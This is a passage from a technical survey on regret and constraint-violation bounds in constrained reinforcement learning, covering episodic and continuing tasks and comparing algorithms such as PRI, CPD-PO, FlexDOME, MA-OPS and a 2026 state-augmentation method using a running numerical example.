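Liu and colleagues choose the parameters only for returning a good policy. To make regret and violation both of order √(SAH³K), we can take τ = √(SAH³/K), U = 2H/τ, m = 4H⁴/τ⁴ and ε₁ = τ/(2H√m). In the running example, τ is about 0.57, U is about 71, m is 6.25 million and ε₁ is about 0.000006. Regret and violation are then each of order 566,000. These orders match both the unconstrained lower bound on regret and the joint bound (ζ/H)·R + V ≥ c′·√(SAH³K). The parameter choices don't involve ζ, although the algorithm lists it as an input.

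For zero violation, the planner uses b − Δ instead, with Δ a large enough multiple of √(SAH³/K) to cover the other terms. By the tightening lemma, this costs at most HΔK/ζ in reward, so regret is of order

√(SAH⁵K)/ζ,

or 5.66 million. The learner now needs a lower bound on ζ, so that it can keep Δ below ζ/2 and set U. The result matches the lower bound from the hidden-combination instance with a safe branch; the published discounted theorem alone would leave a gap of √H. Intermediate values of Δ remove part of the violation at H/ζ units of regret per unit, so the algorithm can reach any point on the joint lower bound. Liu and colleagues describe their work as building on a known safe policy, but neither the algorithm nor the theorems use one.

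The bounds match only in their rates. The upper bound also has a factor of √(log⁵(SAHK/δ)), which is about 2,700 for a million episodes and δ = 0.05, so the guaranteed regret is far above the 20 million in reward available. With this factor included and a constant of 1, Δ falls below ζ/2 only after about 37 trillion episodes. Planning also takes a lot of computation. The learner needs a new plan only when the model changes, but each plan requires solving 6.25 million ordinary MDPs, and m grows like K².

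### Triple-Q and PRI

Model-free algorithms store one value for each combination of step, state and action instead of estimating transition probabilities. In the running example, that means storing 800 numbers instead of about 8,000. Triple-Q (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2022) runs Q-learning, the standard model-free method, with a fixed weight on the constraint for a block of episodes, then adjusts the weight according to the violation. Zhou and colleagues give its expected signed violation as zero and its regret as H⁴√(SA)·K^(4/5)/ζ. This regret is 32 billion in the running example and drops below the trivial bound HK only when K exceeds 10²².

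Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, PRI (Pruning-Refinement-Identification), has regret of order H√K and zero signed violation in expectation on well-separated problems. It uses the fact that, with one constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state at one step.

In the pruning phase, the learner looks for actions it doesn't need. It runs Triple-Q for K^0.25 episodes with all remaining actions and again with one action removed. If the average rewards differ by at most 4/K^0.03 and the reduced problem still meets the constraint, the learner drops the action. It repeats each comparison and goes by the majority result. With one constraint, at most two deterministic policies remain. In the refinement phase, the learner spends K episodes estimating their rewards and utilities and adjusting how often to play each. In the identification phase, it plays the resulting mixture for another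 K episodes and counts its visits to turn the mixture into a single policy.

After pruning, the learner only has to find the weight of the mixture, a single number, so S and A do not appear in H√K. The final bound omits a factor of 1/ζ because it treats ζ as a constant. This factor arises because PRI tightens the constraint by log²K/√K, which can reduce reward by up to H√K·log²K/ζ, by the tightening lemma.

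S and A return in the condition that K be "sufficiently large". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this without giving the threshold, but we can estimate it from Triple-Q's regret bound. After n episodes, Triple-Q's average loss is at most about H⁴√(SA)/(ζ·n^(1/5)). To detect that an action matters, this has to be smaller than the gap σ that removing the action would cause. With n = K^(1/4), the condition is

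K ≥ (H⁴√(SA)/(ζσ))²⁰,

so SA enters to the tenth power. For σ = 1 the threshold is about 10¹¹⁴ episodes.

The proof requires this, but the algorithm may need far less. In a grid-world experiment, PRI had a regret of 169,000, compared with 3.19 million for Triple-Q over the same number of episodes. But Zhou and colleagues gave each comparison 200,000 episodes, whereas the theorem's K^0.25 would have been about 47 with refinement and identification phases of 5 million episodes each. They also stopped unpromising comparisons early.

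The H√K lower bound that matches PRI's rate holds for positive totals, but its proof fails for signed totals in expectation. The stopping rule achieves constant expected regret in the four-state example, so any improvement under PRI's own definition would more likely come from a better algorithm than a better lower bound.

### Positive violation

The lower bound for signed violation also applies to positive violation, so the target is still √(SAH³K) for both regret and violation. Efroni and colleagues achieved √K growth in 2020 with OptCMDP, a linear-programming method. Because OptCMDP solves a large linear program in every episode, later work turned to policy optimisation, which improves the policy one state at a time. In 2024, Müller and colleagues obtained K^0.93 for both regret and violation by damping the oscillation. Zuo and colleagues report that another method from that year, UOpt-RPGPD,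 achieves K^(6/7). For a million episodes, K^0.93 is about 380,000, K^(6/7) is about 139,000, and √K is 1,000.

Stradi and colleagues returned to √K with a policy-optimisation method called CPD-PO. Its price on cost takes only two values. The price is zero if an optimistic estimate puts the current policy within the threshold, and (H + 1)/ζ if not. Apart from estimation error, the learner is therefore maximising

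R(π) − ((H + 1)/ζ)·[C(π) − b]₊.

In the careful-and-bold example, the higher multiplier is 10.5. The bold policy then scores 15 − 21 = −6, the careful policy 9, and the 50-50 mixture 12, which is the maximum. With a constant multiplier of 1.5, all three would have the same Lagrangian value, so nothing would keep the learner near the mixture.

Because the larger Lagrange multiplier is above H/ζ, no policy can score more than π⋆. The shortfall in score is therefore never negative, again apart from estimation error, so negative shortfalls cannot offset positive ones in the sum being bounded. The multiplier can jump between episodes, so Stradi and colleagues update the policy with an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary may change arbitrarily.

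The score is also why the violation bound does not depend on ζ. The higher penalty weight exceeds the multiplier λ⋆ by at least 1/ζ, so by the earlier inequality for penalties, total violation is at most ζ times total shortfall. The shortfall bound is proportional to 1/ζ, so the two factors cancel.

With the usual state count, CPD-PO's leading terms are H⁴S√(AK)/ζ for regret and H⁴S√(AK) for violation. The violation bound exceeds √(SAH³K) by a factor of H^(5/2)√S, or nearly 5,700 in the running example. Most of this gap comes from the policy-optimisation algorithm, whose own regret bound is H³S√(AK), and from the larger Lagrange multiplier, which multiplies that bound by H/ζ. It therefore looks possible to improve the algorithm or its analysis. Liu and colleagues' planner is some evidence for this, since it avoids these factors when violation is signed.

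### Near-constant positive violation

FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, accepts more regret in return for much less violation. Its positive violation grows no faster than a power of log K, and its positive regret is of order K^(5/6). It updates the price and the policy once per episode, damps both with weight τₜ, and tightens the constraint by a margin εₜ that shrinks over time. In episode t, the violation is at most

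[eₜ + (4H/ζ)·τₜ − εₜ]₊,

where eₜ measures how far the current policy is from the optimum of the damped problem. Once the margin exceeds the other two terms, every later episode is safe. The loss of reward is at most eₜ + H·log(A)·τₜ + (H/ζ)·εₜ, so a larger margin increases regret.

A rough calculation explains the exponent 5/6. After t episodes, the error in the estimated model is about t^(−1/2). Damping limits how much this error affects the policy, so eₜ is about √(t^(−1/2)/τₜ), but it also moves the optimum by an amount proportional to τₜ. If τₜ = t^(−c), then eₜ is about t^(−1/4+c/2) and the optimum moves by about t^(−c). These are equal at c = 1/6. The margin must therefore shrink no faster than t^(−1/6). Summing t^(−1/6) over K episodes gives about 1.2·K^(5/6), which is 120,000 for K = 10^6, ignoring constant factors.

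The constants are very large. The analysis allows any amount of violation until about (H³C)³ episodes have passed, where C is another constant that depends on the problem. With H = 20, this is more than 500 billion episodes even if C = 1. In the millionth episode, the prescribed margin would be at least 32, although no policy's total cost can exceed 20. Zuo and colleagues ran experiments with 20 states, five actions and five steps, but they multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵, so the experiments do not test the theorem's margin. With the smaller margin, FlexDOME had almost no violation, while UOpt-RPGPD and the undamped method kept violating the constraint, which supports FlexDOME's design. With a fixed threshold, FlexDOME's regret was slightly higher than that of UOpt-RPGPD.

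Zuo and colleagues state that changing the schedules for the damping and the margin would not be enough for their method to reach √K. An earlier algorithm, CV-OPS from *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, suggests that this limit is specific to their method. CV-OPS starts without a safe policy, violates the constraint until it has learned a policy with margin at least ζ/2, and then stays safe. Up to factors of S, A and H, Zuo and Stradi give its positive violation as 1/ζ⁴ and its signed regret as √K/min{ζ, ζ²} + 1/ζ⁴. With fixed rewards, positive regret exceeds signed regret by at most λ⋆ times positive violation, so CV-OPS also has positive regret of order √K when ζ is fixed.

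CV-OPS solves a convex program in every episode, and its guarantees do not cover the last policy. With parameters set for an accuracy ε, FlexDOME guarantees that its last policy is safe and within order ε of optimal after order ε⁻⁴·log(1/ε) episodes. Averaging the policies of a method with √K rates takes only about 1/ε² episodes, but the result is a mixture of all the policies the learner has played. No lower bound shows that a guarantee for the last policy requires as many episodes as FlexDOME takes.

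### Safety in every episode

A learner that must be safe from the start has to be pessimistic about cost. Suppose it knows that the careful policy's cost is 4 and estimates the bold policy's cost at 8, give or take 0.5. It must then plan for a cost of 8.5, so it can choose the bold policy at most 44 percent of the time instead of 50, which loses 0.33 units of reward per episode. As the estimate improves, it can choose the bold policy more often. The learner must also be optimistic about reward, because otherwise it would have little reason to try anything other than its baseline.

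OptPess-LP, from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, combines the two in a linear program, and plays the baseline until some policy satisfies the pessimistic constraint. Its leading term is H³√(S³AK)/d, if we combine the powers of H and S that Zhou and colleagues give with the margin that Zuo and Stradi give. DOPE ("doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration", 2022) reduced this to H³S√(AK)/d, according to Liu and colleagues. DOPE+ followed in 2025, and Zuo and Stradi give its regret as

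H^(5/2)·S√(AK)/d + H⁵S³A/d².

Dividing the leading term by the lower bound √(SAH⁵K)/ζ leaves

√S · ζ/d.

With ζ = 2 and a baseline margin of d = 0.2, this is about 32.

The factor ζ/d comes from relying on the original baseline throughout the run. MA-OPS, the algorithm of Zuo and Stradi, removes it by finding a safer baseline. It is based on the mixing rule of S-OPS, which comes from the same paper as CV-OPS. The learner picks a candidate policy that would be safe if costs were as low as the data allow, and then calculates w, the highest plausible cost of that candidate. If the baseline's cost is at most β, the learner plays the baseline with probability

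(w − b)/(w − β)

and the candidate otherwise, which keeps the expected cost at or below b. When w ≤ b it plays only the candidate. With b = 6 and β = 5, a learner that knows nothing about the candidate sets w = 20 and plays it once in 15 episodes on average. Once w has fallen to 9, it plays the candidate once in four.

Under the rule, the probability of playing the baseline times its margin equals the probability of playing the candidate times its estimated excess, w − b. The expected number of baseline episodes is therefore at most 1/d times the sum of these excesses, each weighted by the probability of playing the candidate. This weighted sum is of order √K because the learner gets data about the candidate only in episodes where it plays the candidate. The original analysis of S-OPS summed the excesses without the weights and then used the worst-case probability of playing the candidate,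 d/H, which made the bound larger by a factor of H/d when d is below 1.

MA-OPS first ignores reward and searches for a policy with a large margin, while mixing keeps every episode of the search safe. With high probability, its optimistic estimate of ζ is never too low and its pessimistic estimate of the candidate's margin is never too high. When the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, the candidate becomes the new baseline, with a margin of at least ζ/2. If the optimistic estimate falls to 2d first, the learner keeps the original baseline. The search takes at most order H⁴S²A/(dζ) episodes, or 160 million in the example, regardless of K. The learner then runs S-OPS with the new baseline, and total regret is of order

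H³S√(AK)/ζ + H⁵S³A/(dζ).

The leading term no longer contains d. It exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(HS), about 14. Compared with the leading term of DOPE+, it has an extra factor of √H but no factor of ζ/d. DOPE+ therefore has the smaller leading term when the original baseline is good enough that d exceeds ζ/√H, which is 0.45 when ζ = 2.

MA-OPS proves that the gap of ζ/d was due to the algorithms. The source of the extra √H is less clear. MA-OPS lets an adversary change the losses between episodes, while the lower bound uses fixed rewards. The adversarial problem may be harder, in which case a tighter lower bound could close part of the gap.

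The evidence suggests that the √S gap comes from loose upper bounds. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra terms in the bounds for OptPess-LP and DOPE to a loose treatment of the dependence between P̂ and V̂, which their own proof avoids. Nobody seems to have extended their argument to safety in every episode, where the pessimistic cost estimate must hold for every policy the learner plays.

With fixed rewards, combining MA-OPS and DOPE+ could narrow the gap. The search in MA-OPS does not use the losses, so a learner could run it first and then give DOPE+ the baseline it finds. The leading term would be of order H^(5/2)·S√(AK)/ζ, which exceeds the lower bound by only a factor of √S. This bound comes from a short derivation, not a published result, and it assumes that DOPE+ works with only an upper limit on the baseline's cost. According to Liu and colleagues, DOPE requires the exact cost.

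### The bounds side by side

The last column of the table gives the number of episodes at which each regret bound falls below HK, the most a learner can lose. It uses S = 10, A = 4, H = 20, ζ = 2 and d = 0.2, and it ignores constants and logarithms. Some of the lower bounds for zero violation come from the short derivations in earlier sections.

| Violation | Method | Regret | Violation bound | Prior knowledge | Episodes needed |
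|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Lower bound | √(SAH³K), or √(SAH⁵K)/ζ with zero violation | (ζ/H)·R + V ≥ √(SAH³K) | | |
| Signed | Liu and colleagues, relaxed threshold | √(SAH³K) | √(SAH³K) | rewards, costs | 800 |
| Signed | Liu and colleagues, stricter threshold | √(SAH⁵K)/ζ | 0 | rewards, costs, ζ | 80,000 |
| Signed, expected | Triple-Q | H⁴√(SA)·K^(4/5)/ζ | 0 | no safe policy | 10²² |
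| Signed, expected | PRI | H√K/ζ | 0 | problem is well-separated | 10¹¹⁴ for a gap of 1 |
| Positive | Lower bound | as for signed | as for signed | | |
| Positive | OptCMDP | √K, other factors omitted | √K, other factors omitted | no safe policy | |
| Positive | CPD-PO | H⁴S√(AK)/ζ | H⁴S√(AK) | ζ | 6.4 billion |
| Positive | FlexDOME | K^(5/6), other factors omitted | near-constant | ζ | over 500 billion |
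| Positive | CV-OPS | √K/min{ζ, ζ²} + 1/ζ⁴, other factors omitted | 1/ζ⁴ | no safe policy | |
| Safe in every episode | Lower bound | √(SAH⁵K)/ζ + H³/(dζ) | 0 | | |
| Safe in every episode | OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/d | 0 | safe policy and its cost | at least 16 billion |
| Safe in every episode | DOPE | H³S√(AK)/d | 0 | safe policy and its cost | at least 1.6 billion |
| Safe in every episode | DOPE+ | H^(5/2)·S√(AK)/d + H⁵S³A/d² | 0 | safe policy | 17 billion |
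| Safe in every episode | MA-OPS | H³S√(AK)/ζ + H⁵S³A/(dζ) | 0 | safe policy, limit on its cost | 1.8 billion |

The bounds for DOPE+ and MA-OPS take many episodes to become informative, mainly because of the terms that don't grow with K. The leading term of the DOPE+ bound falls below HK after 80 million episodes, but with the additional term H⁵S³A/d², the full bound does so only after 17 billion. For MA-OPS, the additional term is 32 billion, while the corresponding lower bound H³/(dζ) is 20,000.

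The lower and upper bounds both look improvable. The lower bound has no factor of S or A because it comes from a problem with only one decision. Zhang and colleagues achieved the optimal rate in ordinary MDPs without a long initial period, which suggests that learning the transitions does not inherently require the S³ in the upper bounds. It is not known whether their method can work when every exploratory policy must be safe.

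## Continuing tasks that never reset

Some tasks have no episodes. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* gives the example of a wireless transmitter that must use little power while keeping its average packet queue short. In an average-reward CMDP, the learner takes T steps without being reset to a starting state, and the transition probabilities stay the same throughout. The learner aims to maximise the long-run average reward per step while keeping the long-run average cost per step at or below b.

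The threshold and the Slater margin are now amounts per step. Dividing by the horizon of 20 turns the running example into b = 0.3 and ζ = 0.1, and a million episodes become T = 20 million steps. With J⋆ as the best feasible average reward,

Regret(T) = Σₜ [J⋆ − r(sₜ,aₜ)]

Violation(T) = Σₜ [c(sₜ,aₜ) − b].

Both totals are signed and use the rewards and costs the learner receives, not their expected values. So even a learner that plays the best policy from the start can have totals that vary between runs by order √T.

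### What replaces the horizon

Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step while it is up and nothing while it is down. It breaks down with probability 0.01 per step, and a repair succeeds with probability 0.05 per step. In the long run it is up five sixths of the time, so its average reward is 0.833 per step.

The diameter D is the longest expected travel time between any two states, using the fastest policy for each trip. Here it is 100 steps, the average time until a working machine breaks down. The bias of a state is the extra total reward a policy collects by starting there instead of in its long-run mix of states, and the span is the difference between the largest and smallest bias. An average repair takes 20 steps and loses 0.833 per step compared with the long-run average, so a breakdown loses 16.7 units of reward in total, which is the span. The diameter is much larger because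 it counts the trip from working to broken, which a learner has no reason to make.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) also uses two quantities that are finite in an ergodic MDP, where every policy keeps visiting every state without a fixed cycle. The mixing time is how long the slowest policy takes to get close to its long-run mix of states. The hitting time is one divided by the smallest long-run share of time that any policy spends in any state. For the machine, the mixing time is 31 steps and the hitting time is 6.

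The transient time B is the longest expected time before a policy reaches the states it will keep revisiting. For the machine, B is zero. If the machine began in a test phase that ended with probability 0.02 at each step and never recurred, B would be 50.

In an episodic task, the reset limits the damage from a mistake to the rest of the episode. Without resets, the learner has to recover on its own, which may be impossible. Suppose the first action takes the learner to one of two states it can never leave, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with no reward. The learner can't know which is which when it chooses, so in one of the two possible arrangements its expected regret is at least T/2. Theorists therefore usually assume that the MDP is weakly communicating, which means that the learner can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves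 for good.

A constraint adds another difficulty. An episodic learner can choose at random between a careful and a bold policy before each episode, but a continuing learner has to travel between the states that the two policies use. Suppose one room has a reward and a cost of 1 per step, another has neither, and b = 0.5. The step out of the first room has a cost of 1 and no reward. The learner should spend half its time in each room and move as rarely as possible. A stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, must leave the first room with some fixed probability p, and it earns at most 0.5·(1 − p) per step on average. A smaller p is always better, but with p = 0 the learner never leaves, so no stationary policy is optimal.

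### The unconstrained lower bound

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved in 2010 that every algorithm for ordinary average-reward MDPs has expected regret of at least order √(DSAT) on some instance. As in the episodic case, the rate comes from a hidden action. In one example, about S/2 machines break down with probability 1/D per step, and every repair action succeeds with probability 1/D except one, which is slightly more likely to succeed.

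The learner tries each of about SA combinations of machine and repair action about T/(SA) times. Successes are rare, so it cannot reliably detect a difference in success probability much smaller than √(SA/(DT)). Because each repair affects about D later steps, a difference of that size changes the share of time a machine is up by about D times as much, or √(DSA/T). This is the loss per step, so the total loss is √(DSAT).

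Ignoring constants, the rate √(DSAT) is about 126,000 when D = 20, S = 10, A = 4 and T = 20 million steps. It matches the episodic rate √(H²SAK) for transitions that are the same at every step, with T = HK and D in place of the remaining factor of H.

As with episodes, giving every step the same cost b − ζ extends the bound to CMDPs.

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* claims a larger lower bound, of order DS√(AT log T), on a weighted sum of regret and violations. This matches, up to logarithms, the upper bound for UCRL2, a standard algorithm for ordinary MDPs. The lower bound is doubtful as a general claim. If the weight on violation is the optimal multiplier λ⋆, the weighted sum is the regret in an ordinary MDP with reward r − λ⋆(c − b). When λ⋆ is of order 1, algorithms whose regret matches √(DSAT) up to logarithms would achieve a smaller weighted sum than the bound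 allows.

### From T^(2/3) to √T

UCRL2 plans in the most favourable model that fits the data and ignores cost. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* shows this failing in a two-state example, where reward and cost are both 1 in one state and 0 in the other. If the learner's best action enters the rewarding state with probability 0.6, and every other move has probability 0.5, UCRL2's average cost approaches 0.545. With a cost threshold of 0.52, its total violation after 20 million steps is about 509,000.

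The paper's own algorithm, UCRL-CMDP, chooses a model and a policy together and requires the policy to meet the threshold in that model. Its expected regret and violation are of order T^(2/3). Ignoring all other factors, that is about 74,000 for 20 million steps, compared with 4,500 for √T. The analysis assumes the MDP is unichain, meaning that every policy has a single set of states it keeps revisiting, but it does not require a positive Slater margin.

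Chen and colleagues trace the gap between T^(2/3) and √T to the span of the planned values. The effect of an error in the estimated transitions is proportional to this span. In an ordinary MDP, the span of UCRL2's plan is at most D, because the learner can travel from any state to a better one in about D steps, giving up at most 1 unit of reward per step. This argument fails with a constraint because the trip may incur too much of the constrained cost. According to Chen and colleagues, two 2021 papers that claimed better rates appear to be wrong because they overlooked this problem.

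For ergodic CMDPs, Chen and colleagues' algorithm plays one policy for a long stretch, estimates that policy's bias from the observed rewards and costs, and then changes the policy slightly, without planning in an estimated model. It keeps the changes small because the learner starts each new policy in whatever state the old one left it in, and the loss from this depends on how much the bias has changed. The algorithm also uses a slightly stricter threshold to offset the remaining violation.

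The regret is of order √T/ζ, and the signed violation does not grow with T. Both bounds contain high powers of the mixing and hitting times. For the machine, which has a mixing time of 31, a hitting time of 6, two states and a slack of 0.1, the violation bound is over a trillion before constants and logarithms. The prescribed stretch is about 1.75 million steps, so the learner would have only 11 stretches in 20 million steps.

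One algorithm for weakly communicating CMDPs cuts the run into stretches and solves a linear program for each, as if it were an episode starting in the current state. Each stretch adds an error of up to the span of the best policy, so using fewer, longer stretches reduces the total from this source. But planned values can vary by as much as the length of a stretch, so longer stretches also amplify estimation errors. The length that best balances these effects is (T/(S²A))^(1/3), or about 37 steps in the running example. It gives regret and violation of order (S²A)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), multiplied by one plus the relevant span.

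Limiting the span in the linear program improves both rates to √T, but it makes the program non-convex, and no efficient way to solve it is known.

### Putting the violation into the state

In September 2026, Yu and colleagues published what they describe as the first computationally efficient algorithm with √T regret and violation for weakly communicating CMDPs. It adds one number z to the state, the total violation so far. The learner then solves an ordinary MDP with the reward

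r(s,a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the total after the step. The function Φ is 0 for negative z, Λz²/(2W) for z between 0 and W, and a straight line of slope Λ beyond that, with Λ = 2/ζ and W = √T.

The slope of Φ acts as the penalty rate for further violation. In the running example, Λ is 20 and W is about 4,472, so the rate is zero while the learner is within its budget, about 4.5 when z = 1,000, and 20 once z reaches W. Because z is part of the state, the rate can change while the reward function stays fixed. An ordinary multiplier method also raises its penalty rate after violations, but by changing the reward function. If it updates the rate once every H steps, the standard analysis leaves an error of order √(HT), because the rate can jump by an amount proportional to H. An earlier 2026 method by Yu, Baek and Lee has this problem and reaches only T^(2/3).

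When we add up the modified rewards, all the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving

total modified reward = total reward − Φ(final z).

A regret bound for the larger MDP therefore gives, after accounting for the use of finite stretches,

Regret(T) + Φ(final z) ≤ Õ(√T).

Since Φ is never negative, this bounds regret. In these units λ⋆ is at most 1/ζ, while Φ increases by 2/ζ per unit of violation when z is large. The earlier inequality for penalties above λ⋆ then implies that violation is also of order √T, including random fluctuations of the same order. The linear part of Φ keeps the reward on a single step bounded, whereas a purely quadratic penalty could make that reward grow with z.

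Adding z does not make the transitions harder to learn. The costs are known, so z changes in a known way, and every visit to a state and action provides data about the same transition probabilities, whatever the value of z. Planning takes more computation. The algorithm rounds z to a grid with about 4T^(3/2) values, and the whole run takes order S²A·T^(5/2) operations, which is polynomial but comes to about 7 × 10²⁰ for 20 million steps.

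The algorithm works in stretches of √T steps and limits how much its value estimates can vary between states with the same z. Setting that limit requires ζ and the best feasible policy's spans for reward and cost, hᵣ and h_c. The proof also assumes that an optimal stationary policy exists and has the same average reward and cost from every starting state. Chen and colleagues cite a textbook theorem for this assumption, but the two-room example shows it can fail in a weakly communicating CMDP.

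The resulting bounds, up to logarithms, are

regret: (hᵣ + (h_c + h_c² + 1)/ζ)·S²A√T

violation: (hᵣ + h_c + h_c²)·S²A√T + h_λ√T,

where h_λ is the span for the combined reward r − λ⋆c. The violation bound has no explicit factor of 1/ζ, but h_λ can be large when λ⋆ is. The squared span comes from random fluctuations in cost under the best policy, which move z up and down and so change the price. Part of the factor S²A arises because the algorithm updates its visit counts only between stretches. The other main term in the proof has S^(3/2)√A.

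If both spans are 20, the regret bound is about 7.6 billion for 20 million steps, and it falls below T only after about 3 trillion steps. The algorithm did much better than this bound in an experiment with eight states, two actions and 32,000 steps. Its regret and violation were sublinear and lower than those of the method of Yu, Baek and Lee. The linear program of Chen and colleagues collected more reward than the best feasible policy but kept violating the constraint. For these runs, Yu and colleagues omitted constants and logarithms from the exploration bonus and used a tighter limit on the values, so the experiment tests the algorithm's design but not the theorem's parameters.

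| Method | Transition structure | Regret | Violation | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL-CMDP | unichain | T^(2/3), expected | T^(2/3), expected | yes |
| Chen and colleagues, policy optimisation | ergodic | √T | constant | yes |
| Chen and colleagues, linear program | weakly communicating | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | yes |
| Chen and colleagues, with span limits | weakly communicating | √T | √T | no known method |
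| Yu and colleagues | weakly communicating | √T | √T | yes |

### What a simulator can settle

The dependence on S, A and the slack is clearer when the learner has a simulator and only has to return a good policy. Wei and colleagues show that the following numbers of samples are enough, up to logarithms:

relaxed feasibility: SA(B + h)/ε²

strict feasibility: SA(B + h)/(ε²ζ²)

ε is the permitted loss per step, and h bounds the span of every deterministic policy for both reward and cost. With B = 0, h = 20, ε = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, the two quantities are 320,000 and 32 million, the same as in the discounted example with γ = 0.95.

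Their algorithm replaces the average with a discounted sum over a very long horizon. For strict feasibility, the horizon 1/(1−γ) is 128(B + h)/(εζ), or 512,000 steps here. With that horizon, the general discounted bound would give an enormous number of samples. Wei and colleagues avoid this by assuming a bound on the total variance of future rewards and costs under each policy.

The lower bound for strict feasibility has the same form, and its proof has two parts. The part for the span hides one special action among on the order of SA candidates, as in the discounted proof, but uses a weakly communicating CMDP whose span is proportional to D. The special action changes a transition probability by order εζ/D. One sample provides only order ε²ζ²/D nats of information, so each candidate needs about D/(ε²ζ²) samples. This part also covers algorithms that choose their samples adaptively. The part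 for B covers only balanced algorithms, which sample every state-action pair equally often. The upper and lower bounds therefore match for balanced algorithms, given the variance condition.

A learner on a single trajectory has to reach a state before trying an action there, and its regret and violation include what it incurs on the way. If the process leaves a state for good, the learner cannot go back for more data, so the B part of the lower bound does not bound its regret.

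The returned policy is also a mixture that draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it forever. In the two-room example, a mixture that draws "stay in the first room" or "stay in the second" with equal probability has an expected average cost of 0.5, which counts as feasible. But any single run has an average cost near 0 or 1. To get 0.5 within one run, the learner must keep switching rooms. A regret upper bound would have to include the losses from these moves and from exploration.

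As with episodes, the span part of the lower bound applies to online learners that return a policy. If low regret and no violation over T steps could always be converted into a good feasible policy, the span part would imply a lower bound on regret of order √(SAhT)/ζ. With episodes, averaging the policies played gives such a policy. A continuing learner may change its policy at every step, and a policy based on its visit counts may behave differently in the long run, so the conversion needs a new argument.

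We can get the bound without returning a policy. The derivation below starts from the unconstrained theorem and has not been published. In the hidden-repair problem, let every action earn 1, and let each step cost 1 in a down state and 0 in an up state. Let b be the lowest average cost any policy can achieve. We then add a pause action to every state, which earns nothing, costs b − ζ and leaves the state unchanged.

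The best policy never pauses, so regret R is exactly the number of pauses. Each pause lowers the violation V by ζ, while wrong repairs raise it by the same amount as they would raise regret in the original problem. Up to a term of order D,

E[V] + ζ·E[R] = expected loss from wrong repairs.

A learner could keep the right side small by pausing most of the time, but then R would exceed T/2. Doubling the coefficient of R covers that case, provided that T is at least of order DSA/ζ², or 80,000 steps in the running example. This gives

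2ζ·E[R] + E[V] ≥ c·√(DSAT)

for some constant c. With zero expected violation, regret is therefore at least of order √(DSAT)/ζ, or 1.26 million in the running example before constants. The lower bound grows like √(SA), while the bounds of Yu and colleagues grow like S²A, so the rate in T is settled up to logarithms but the dependence on the size of the problem is not.
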